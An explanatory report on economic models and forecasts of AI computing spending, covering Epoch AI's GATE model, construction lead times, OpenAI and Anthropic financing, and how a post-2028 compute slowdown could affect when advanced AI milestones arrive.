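The planner picks the path that gives a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. Spending on AI reduces consumption now but increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks and do more work on each. This raises output in later years, and the planner can then reinvest part of the gain.

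Epoch AI's *GATE* includes a steep adjustment cost for computing, because making many chips in a short time raises the cost of each further chip. The planner therefore has a reason to spread purchases over several years. The model has a similar cost for other capital.

Even so, in the default simulation the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is about fifty times the total capital spending of the five largest technology companies that year.

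Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain the figure by how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. If wages are a fair measure of the gain, bringing full automation forward by six months is worth $25 trillion. Discounting future gains doesn't change the result much. At a discount rate of 5% a year, with full automation ten years away, the investment would have to bring it forward by about ten months, rather than six, to be worth the same amount.

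Potlogea and Ho, who present these results for Epoch AI, built GATE for qualitative insights and don't treat the results as a forecast. They call its default growth predictions, including 23% for the world economy in 2027, "far too aggressive to be plausible". The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode on the model, were also startled by the 23% figure. Potlogea and Ho say they aren't sure why investment in the model is so far from actual spending. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, may not know what it would cost to automate physical work, or may see something the model gets wrong.

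They also tested two explanations by changing the simulation:

- AI developers may capture only a small part of the value of their research. Allowing for this barely changed investment in 2025.
- Investors may not know how much work AI can automate. Adding an even chance that AI never gets beyond 30% of tasks cut investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

Fifteen per cent is still about $16 trillion. The cut is probably small because the bad outcome in this test is mild. In the default simulation, the world economy may already grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. An investor who thought AI might stall at 5% of tasks would have much more reason to hold back. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes the model as reinvesting over a fifth of yearly output in AI even under uncertainty, but the 15% figure covers only the first year.

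The $25 trillion already includes adjustment costs. They reduce how much computing power the money buys in the first year, but they aren't steep enough to make the planner wait.

GATE comes close to the calculation that Cotra suggested as an improvement on her Apollo comparison. Like her, Potlogea and Ho see some reason to believe that investment in AI is lower than would be worthwhile. The gap between the model and actual spending is weak evidence for this, because the same gap would appear if the model overstated the returns. The model's planner also counts benefits to everyone, while a company has to earn its money back from customers while competing with other companies.

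In the default simulation, the planner knows from the start what AI will be able to do, so spending begins at a large share of output. If that share stays roughly constant, AI spending grows about as fast as the economy from the first year, with no initial period in which it grows much faster. The economy itself, however, grows very fast.

### Whether better algorithms raise or lower spending

In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew wide attention with models that matched competitors' models while using about a tenth of the training computation. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would spend less on chips. Epoch AI argued that they would probably spend more, and that the effect on spending depends on how easily AI can replace other things that people pay for.

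Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard textbook case, when the price of AI changes relative to other prices,

AI spending ÷ other spending is proportional to (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

Suppose better algorithms make AI ten times cheaper. If σ is 2, buyers switch to AI so readily that its spending ratio rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, they buy more AI, but not enough to offset the lower price, so the ratio falls by a factor of about three. If σ is 1, the ratio stays the same.

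The price of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As computing got cheaper, the share of American GDP spent on computers first rose, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, and then fell, to about 0.6% in early 2025. One possible explanation for the fall is that the market filled up. A second smartphone is of little use to someone who already has one, however cheap it is.

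AI spending could follow the same course if AI stays at the level of a chatbot. Once everybody has a good one, halving the cost of running it would mostly halve what people spend on it. Epoch AI expects a different course because AI may learn to do most kinds of work, which would give companies reason to spend up to what they now pay in wages. Wages are about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware.

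The essay also points out that spending on AI computing grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved about threefold a year. Better algorithms therefore didn't stop spending from rising, but this doesn't establish that they caused the rise. Some improvements, including several of DeepSeek's, also work at the largest scales, so they make a big training run more valuable as well as making a small one cheaper. This is a more direct reason to think that better algorithms increase spending.

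Davidson's model and GATE both treat different tasks as poor substitutes for one another, with default elasticities of substitution (σ) of about 0.67 and 0.61 respectively. Within a task, AI replaces people completely once it can do the task. When AI gets cheaper at the tasks it already does, those tasks take a smaller share of spending, as farming did when machines made food cheap. AI's total share can therefore keep rising only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. If it stopped, better algorithms would eventually lower its share of the economy, and spending could level off well below any ceiling.

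### A faster economy after the switch

The earlier $1 billion example can test whether the economy-limited phase has to be slow. Its kinked path reaches the 1% ceiling in 2031.4, and it requires 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than in 2025.

The table varies only how fast the economy grows after the switch. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in computation growth, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

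| Economic growth after the switch | Years for spending to double | Date the requirement is met | Date if algorithms depend on computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 2040.4 | 2051.7 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2040.0 | 2048.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2039.1 | 2043.3 |

If the economy grows 30% a year, spending limited by it doubles about as often as on Cotra's path between 2025 and the ceiling, which she considered a normal build-up. Growth of 10% a year would be extraordinary for the world economy, but spending would still grow far more slowly than before the switch.

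The effect on dates depends mostly on whether better algorithms require more computation. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of spending, even 30% growth brings the date forward by only 15 months, but if improving them takes ever more computation for experiments, the same growth brings it forward by more than eight years.

### Assuming the success being forecast

The last row of the table arguably assumes what it is supposed to predict. In GATE's default simulation, the economy grows more than 30% a year only after AI has automated roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. An economy could hardly grow that fast from 2031 unless developers had already built something close to the system that this growth is supposed to help them afford.

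Davidson's model answers the logical part of this objection because growth can speed up before AI automates everything. AI that does a tenth of the work makes the economy a little larger, which pays for slightly better AI, and so on. Each year's budget depends only on what AI can already do. Potlogea and Ho find a similar pattern in a model that includes investor uncertainty, uncaptured research benefits and a ban on displaced workers changing tasks. World output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

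But the feedback takes time, and in Davidson's simulations most of the growth comes just before the end. If the economy grew at 30% a year instead of 3% for two years, the ceiling on spending would be 1.6 times as high. If algorithms improve threefold each year, that brings the date in the example forward by about four months. Early automation shortens timelines more by speeding up research on chips and algorithms than by enlarging the economy.

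AI also grows the economy only when people use it. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)* argues that new technologies such as robots would cause shortages in their supply chains, and that established industries would resist them. Davidson's median time from 20% to 100% automation is about three years. If businesses took three years to adopt each new system, the economy and the ceiling it sets on spending would hardly have changed by the time AI could do everything. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, where adoption doesn't depend on public acceptance, so delays would weaken the feedback through research less.

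Some economists doubt that the growth will come. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. If he is right, the ceiling on spending after a decade would be less than 2% higher than without AI, and a fixed 3% growth rate would be a good assumption.

Spending could still rise before the economy does if investors paid in advance for growth they expected. GATE's planner does this from the first year, but real investors would need similar confidence to do the same. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that uncertain returns will instead lead them to invest in steps, checking what each product earns before paying for a larger one. It also predicts longer construction delays as the projects grow.

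## Slowing before any ceiling: construction times and cautious investors

Spending growth may slow long before the economy forces it to. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued this in a September 2025 essay, which predicted that investment would rise in steps and that construction delays would lengthen. Larger steps bring longer delays because building a chip factory takes much longer than renting chips. The argument applies to a developer's total spending on computing, though a single training run can avoid the slowdown for a while.

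### Steps instead of a leap

Edelman and Ho expect investors, unlike GATE's planner, to fund expansion roughly tenfold at a time, with a chance to stop after each step. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, and investors would lose much of that if they had overestimated the returns. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

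Edelman thinks investors will put in roughly ten times the AI industry's current revenue, so $10 billion of revenue would attract $100 billion of investment. She gave this rule of thumb in a 2025 podcast with Sevilla about the next 15 years of AI.

Long projects make the uncertainty worse, because investors have to forecast demand further ahead. A data centre takes about one to two years to build. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound, and that the range of outcomes becomes very wide one to two years out.

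### What each size of investment has to wait for

Edelman and Ho estimate lead times for six sizes of investment:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in computing | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
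| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Customers can reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips from cloud companies within days. Buying tens of thousands takes months of negotiation and delivery, and Meta waited six months for an extra 10,000. Even larger orders need a new building and power supply. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and engineers then have to install and tune them. An investment of $300 billion could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made only one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, so Edelman and Ho think such an investment would require new factories.

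They conclude that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of lead time. A straight line fitted to the middle of each range gives the same answer. But the new factory is the only entry above $30 billion, so the estimate for scales developers have not yet reached depends heavily on it.

Power may take longer to secure than the table suggests. In an earlier report on scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could get large new supplies within three to five years of deciding to pay for them. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build.

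### From $15 billion to $1 trillion

Edelman and Ho apply their rule to OpenAI, which they estimate had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. Its spending on computing had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion a year later, or 2.2-fold. At that rate, $15 billion grows to $1 trillion in

ln(1,000 ÷ 15) / ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

This gives the start of 2031, counting from September 2025. Edelman and Ho round it to "around 2030" and say longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

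They write only that the delays "accumulate", which could mean several things. The total delay in growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion (1.82 factors of ten) depends on how the extra years add up.

| How the delays add up | Total delay in years | Date of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase adds one year | 1.8 | 2032.8 |
| The first tenfold increase adds one year and the second adds two | 2.6 | 2033.7 |
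| Each 2.2-fold increase takes longer by all the lead time added so far | 4.0 | 2035.0 |

Edelman described the second version in the podcast, but only the third gives 2035. In that version, each 2.2-fold increase adds 0.34 years of lead time, since log₁₀ 2.2 is 0.34. The first increase takes one year, the second 1.34, the third 1.68 and so on. OpenAI's computing would be worth $33 billion in late 2026, $160 billion in late 2029 and $773 billion in early 2034. If lead time instead rises continuously, an expansion that would have taken n years on the old trend takes

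t = n + 0.17n²

For n = 5.3 this is 10.2 years, which puts the trillion dollars in late 2035.

The versions differ in how much investors wait. If OpenAI kept placing orders on the old schedule but received them later, the delay would equal the extra lead time of the last order, or 1.8 years. The third version assumes that OpenAI waits for each order before placing the next, which adds more than two years. The delay also depends on how often investors pause. If they waited after every half-year of trend growth instead of every year, the same rule would delay the trillion dollars until about 2040. So 2035 is only one of the dates consistent with the argument's premises.

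The lead-time estimate is also uncertain. The post uses one year per tenfold increase for its projection, but later says the increase could plausibly be "4 months instead of 8 months". In the third version, changing eight months to four moves the date from 2033.7 to 2032.3.

On the path to 2035, spending growth falls a little with each step, as on the Gompertz path, but no ceiling causes the slowdown. Spending is still growing by about a third a year when OpenAI reaches $1 trillion. At GPT-4's ratio of purchase cost to amortised cost, a training run on $1 trillion of hardware would cost about $50 billion, which is below Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP, or about $330 billion by then.

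This slowdown can delay AI timelines as much as a ceiling can. If spending grows at a steady 2.2-fold rate, and hardware and algorithms improve as in the earlier $1 billion example, effective compute rises by nine orders of magnitude in 9.5 years. The continuous version of the lead-time path adds about two years, or about six if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computation. In the earlier example, a 1% ceiling added 1.6 and 6.8 years, respectively.

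### How fast companies were building in 2026

Edelman and Ho list several reasons why lead times might not grow so much. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for speed, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. Robots or AI designers might eventually shorten construction. But nobody has much evidence on how much time extra money saves, and Edelman and Ho doubt that it would save enough to prevent a slowdown.

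Data centres, at least, have been built quickly. The largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record has risen nearly tenfold over that trend, and the rule predicts that such an increase adds about a year of lead time. There is no obvious sign of a recent slowdown, though a single fitted growth rate could hide one.

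These building times leave out part of the lead time. When Epoch AI measures how long sites take to reach a gigawatt, it starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible. By then the developer has found a site, arranged a power connection and obtained some of the permits. Edelman and Ho start earlier, when someone plans the project.

Chip supply is a better test of their argument, since chip factories have the longest lead times in the table. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, not the supply of the processors themselves. TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on more capacity, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

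Suppliers may be more cautious than AI investors. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that makers of turbines, transformers and copper wire would also need new factories, which last for decades. At usual profit margins, these factories are worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. If a supplier needs twenty years to recover its investment, an AI developer can't get it to expand faster without offering higher prices or a long contract, even if the developer expects to recover its own money in five.

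Growth in worldwide computing capacity has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

### Whether investors waited

Anthropic's expansion is a test of the claim that investors wait for results. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

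About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from the sale, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks that promise, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15 billion pays for five data centres, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

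The $50 billion plan looks similar in size to one of Edelman and Ho's steps. It is about seven times Anthropic's computing costs for 2025, which were about $6.8 billion by Epoch AI's figures for research and for serving users. It is also about six times the company's revenue at the time, which is below the factor of ten in Edelman's rule.

The timing fits their argument less well, because the lenders didn't wait to see whether the last expansion paid off. The lenders will release the chip money in about 16 stages, but each stage depends on the delivery of equipment, not on what the equipment earns. Part of the risk has also moved to Broadcom and Google, whose incomes are more stable than Anthropic's. That can continue only as long as suppliers are willing to back much larger sums.

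Investors may also learn about returns sooner than Edelman and Ho assumed. The two acknowledge that better benchmarks, or laws relating scale to productivity, might predict economic value before deployment. In 2026, revenue from existing products was an early signal. Anthropic's revenue reached a yearly rate of more than $47 billion by May. OpenAI's tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August, as You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number*. These figures show strong demand for current models, but they are weaker evidence about whether a model trained with ten times the computation would earn ten times as much.

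Sources disagree about whether money will become scarce. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. The Information, in an article introducing a panel of executives from three specialised cloud companies, argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. The largest technology companies are also running short of spare cash. Their capital expenditure is growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. They would then have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares. Growth would then depend more on outside investors, whose caution is the first premise of the lead-time argument.

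So far, spending has grown faster than the trend Edelman and Ho started from. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Edelman and Ho project growth of 2.0 to 2.2 times in the first year, depending on the version, so the slowdown they predict would hardly show yet. Starting from the same $15 billion, threefold growth would bring spending to $1 trillion sooner, in mid-2029 without delays and in early 2032 with the delays of the third version.

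### Why training runs can keep growing for longer

A developer whose total computing grows more slowly can still make its training runs larger by using more of its chips for each run or running them for longer. Edelman and Ho thought training computation could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years as developers shifted chips towards training.

Such a shift could probably continue for one or two years. If spending grows 2.2-fold a year and computation per dollar improves 1.35-fold, total computation roughly triples each year. For training computation to grow fivefold a year, the final run's share of the year's computation has to grow 1.7-fold a year. At OpenAI, that share was about a tenth of R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed in its earlier report on scaling that a developer could put perhaps 80% of its capacity into one run for up to nine months. That would take 60%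 of a year's computation, six times OpenAI's share. The final run would reach that level in about three and a half years, but experiments and customers would run short of chips well before then.

The nine-month limit comes from the advantage of starting later. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and is stuck with the chips and algorithms it has when the run begins. A longer run does more work but has to start earlier, with worse technology. If L is the length of the run in years and g is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms, then

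effective compute is proportional to L·e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware, which gives

L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Uncertainty about the two rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

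The limit would be lower if a run also had to keep to its starting budget. With budgets growing 2.4-fold a year, the same formula gives 5.3 months. Epoch AI leaves budget growth out because developers can add new chips during a run. In the podcast, Edelman expected runs of three to six months because developers still have a lot of work to do on a model after pre-training and don't want to wait half a year to start it.

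Longer training runs may explain most of the difference between the growth of training computation and the growth in the speed of training systems. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest systems become about 160 times faster between 2022 and 2026, which is 3.55-fold growth a year. Multiplying this by the 1.4-fold annual growth in run length gives 5.0, the observed growth in training computation. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.5-fold a year even if construction didn't slow. Edelman expected 2.5-fold to threefold growth, though she thought developers could stay near fivefold for a couple of years by using whole data centres for one run. xAI, for example, had trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000.

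Once a developer can't lengthen its training runs or give them a larger share of its chips, its training computation can grow only as fast as its total computing. If that happened in late 2027 on the path that reaches $1 trillion in 2035, growth in training computation would drop from fivefold to about 2.4-fold a year. That drop would be abrupt, as on a kinked path, even though growth in total spending would slow gradually.

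## Recent forecasts with a slowdown around 2030

Several forecasts from late 2025 and 2026 project that computing power for AI will grow rapidly until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They differ on how much this would delay advanced AI, mainly because they make different assumptions about how algorithms improve. If finding better algorithms requires ever larger experiments, progress slows as growth in computing power slows. If AI systems can find better algorithms using the chips that developers already have, progress might even speed up.

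Whitfill and colleagues make a strict version of the first assumption. They forecast the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Their data come from METR, which tests AI systems mainly on software tasks.

### From slower computing to slower progress

The model has four quantities: the time horizon Y, the computation C used for training, the computation E used for experiments, and algorithmic efficiency A. Its first equation says only that the time horizon depends on effective compute:

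Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve, and comes from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β

This growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. E^λ grows λ times as fast as E, and A^β grows β times as fast as A, so

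growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If algorithms improved faster than this, the bottom of the fraction would outgrow the top, and progress would slow until both grew at the same rate again. This adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore it. It takes longer when compute grows slowly, so the slowdown probably starts a little too early in their model.

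The last step returns to the time horizon. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments both grow at the rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which is possible only if γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold yearly growth gives twofold yearly growth.

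With γ estimated at about 0.454 and λ/β at about 0.95, time horizons should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute (0.454 × 1.95). This is reasonably close to OpenAI's data, in which the two have grown at nearly the same rate.

Almost half of compute's effect in this model comes through algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only about 26%, instead of 50%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption about experiments, and the data provide little evidence for or against it.

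### A check on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so any difference in ability should come from computation. If γ is constant, a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training computation is a straight line.

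Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (an R² of 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because the Llama models all trained on the same text whatever their size, so the balance between text and model size varied. To adjust for this, they used the computation that a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

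The check covers only two model families, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Only the Llama models were run on METR's own tests, under less careful conditions than usual. The bigger limitation is that the check holds algorithms fixed, so it supports the first equation but can't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, as the second equation assumes.

The flattening could also be real. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as computation grew, the fit improved to 0.972 and the delays became much longer, with the slowdown postponing a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

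They also use their framework to estimate that algorithms have been improving by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 37, so the estimate rules out very little.

### The projected dates and the 2026 data

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that computation per dollar would improve as it had since 2018. The projected compute follows the old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. The projection has no ceiling tied to the economy, so the slowdown comes entirely from one company's spending forecasts.

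A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress falls in the slow phase.

These delays give a rough estimate of how sharp the assumed slowdown is. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an 80,000 Hours article by Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, the best systems had a 50% time horizon of over 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of about three hours. If time horizons double every seven months, closing that gap takes about 17 months. In the forecast, those 17 months of progress add three years to the delay. Progress that used to take one year must therefore take about three in the slow phase, with compute growing at roughly a third of its earlier rate.

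Time horizons have grown faster than the forecast assumed. Todd reports that they doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months since. But worldwide AI computing capacity grew more slowly after 2024 than in 2023. If growth in time horizons were proportional to growth in compute, it should not have sped up.

The next table updates the forecast from September 2026. It uses 16 hours and three hours as starting values and counts a month as 167 working hours. In the last column, the time horizon grows at a third of its earlier rate from the start of 2028.

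| Doubling time before 2028 | Reliability | One-month time horizon with no slowdown | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 50% | 2028.7 | 2030.0 |
| 7 months | 80% | 2030.1 | 2034.2 |
| 4 months | 50% | 2027.8 | 2027.8 |
| 4 months | 80% | 2028.6 | 2029.9 |

Even at the older pace, AI systems now reach the 50% milestone in 2030, three years earlier than originally forecast, because time horizons have already risen so far. At the newer pace, they reach it before the slowdown begins. At 80% reliability, the slowdown can still delay the milestone by four years, so the original point about stricter standards holds.

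The pace to expect depends on why time horizons began doubling faster. Todd credits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers adjust it to repeat what worked. Reinforcement learning used a tiny part of training computation in 2024, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computing. It now uses more than half, and can grow only about as fast as the total. The speedup to a four-month doubling time may therefore have been a one-off gain, though newer methods could provide another.

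### OpenAI's growing plan

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since 2025. In February 2026 it told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030. By July the figure had reportedly risen to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A company presentation from the same month reportedly gave $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

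The rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may partly reflect a change of definition. Stan points out that the February figure covered compute, while the July presentation covered computing power and infrastructure. The two July figures may also cover different things, so they are not necessarily two successive increases.

A bigger total doesn't mean spending will keep growing at its recent pace. Suppose OpenAI spent $15 billion on computing in 2025 and triples that to $45 billion in 2026. The table shows the constant annual growth rate, starting in 2027, that spending would need to reach each total for 2026 to 2030.

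| Total for 2026–2030 | Yearly growth factor after 2026 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.5 | $231 billion |
| $750 billion | 1.6 | $317 billion |
| $856 billion | 1.7 | $380 billion |

Even the largest plan implies a sharp slowdown from threefold growth, but a milder one than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. With computation per dollar improving 1.38-fold a year, spending growth of 1.7-fold a year gives compute growth of about 2.35-fold. In logarithmic terms, that is about 70% of the old trend, compared with the third they assumed. The comparison is rough because the totals include computing to serve users, and a constant rate would not show any levelling-off near 2030.

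OpenAI has not yet signed contracts for all of this. IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻*, a Chinese report from November 2026, cites an estimate by the investment research firm Bernstein that spending under OpenAI's disclosed computing agreements will total $614 billion through 2030, with a yearly peak of $184 billion in 2031. The estimate assumes that every project finishes on time, so delays or cancellations would lower it. OpenAI can also sign more contracts before 2031, so the peak is not a forecast that growth will end that year.

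OpenAI also needs outside money. It expects to earn $840 billion from 2026 to 2030 and to spend $262 billion on things other than computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. After computing costs, that leaves a shortfall of $278 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), from December, puts the shortfall at $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. If the July total of $278 billion still holds, about $193 billion of it falls in 2028 to 2030, or $64 billion a year. OpenAI would then depend most on investors' willingness to keep funding it in the years when growth slows in these forecasts.

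### When AI does some of the research

Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough to speed up progress without more computing power. In their main model, only experiments improve algorithms, so adding researchers, human or AI, would have no effect.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

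The result could be very different if AI systems counted as researchers. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, then under the appendix's estimates the time horizon would stay on trend if research labour grew about 6.7-fold a year. A company could not hire people at that rate for long, but it might be able to add AI systems that fast. The appendix's formula may overstate how much this would help, because it lets labour replace experiments without limit.

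The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does include AI's own contribution to research. It released a new model in December 2025 and updated it in 2026. One of the model's main milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The project expects compute growth to slow gradually. 80,000 Hours says this roughly matches OpenAI's forecasts, the trend in chip sales and Epoch AI's argument about lead times. It also says growth could start to slow after 2028. Todd cites an estimate that chip production may grow by only 20% a year from 2029, because one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that all the most advanced chip factories need. He says the project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is in line with this. With chips also improving by 30% a year,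 20% growth in production would mean computing power grows by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3), whereas recently it has grown threefold or more each year.

The slowdown has little effect on the project's central date, because the automated coder arrives first. The modellers' preferred method extrapolates how much faster AI makes programmers. One of them puts this speed-up at 2 times in 2026 and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19:

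log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from September 2026, the automated coder arrives in mid-2028.

If the excess takes ten months to double instead of five, the date without a slowdown is early 2030. If the pace of progress also halves at the start of 2029, the date becomes mid-2031. The compute slowdown delays the date by over a year in this slow scenario but doesn't change it in the central one. This calculation simplifies the full model, in which AI's help with research would make up for part of the lost compute.

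The answer depends heavily on how much AI is estimated to speed up work, and people judge this poorly. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The AI Futures modellers suspect that employees overestimate it, so they use a lower figure. Their mid-2026 update also used outdated compute inputs, last revised in December 2025, and one modeller said he had come to expect more capital expenditure.

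### By about 2030, or much later

Todd argues that if AI can't contribute substantially to AI research by 2028–2032, the coming slowdown will considerably reduce the chance of it reaching that point in any given year afterwards. Advanced AI would then most likely arrive either before about 2030 or much later.

He thinks discoveries are most likely while computing and the research workforce are growing fastest. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could in 2028 train a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. Even with the money, developers would run into limits on chips and electricity. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so their share can at most double. They may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would take that to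 40%.

The supply of researchers can't keep growing at its recent rate either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. Todd expects growth in the field's workforce to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do the researchers' work by then. If growth in both computing and the workforce slowed sharply, he thinks progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

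Slower progress lowers the yearly chance of advanced AI, but how far depends on what a forecaster believes about the amount of effective compute it needs. Take someone who thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere within a certain range. If AI hasn't arrived yet,

chance in a given year = orders of magnitude gained that year ÷ orders of magnitude left in the range

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year through 2030 and by a third of an order of magnitude a year afterwards. The table compares a forecaster whose range extends 12 orders of magnitude above the level at the start of 2027 with one whose range extends only six.

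| Chance of advanced AI | Range of 12 orders | Range of 6 orders |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | 8% | 17% |
| In 2030, if not before | 11% | 33% |
| In 2031, if not before | 4% | 17% |
| In 2035, if not before | 5% | 50% |
| By the end of 2030 | 33% | 67% |

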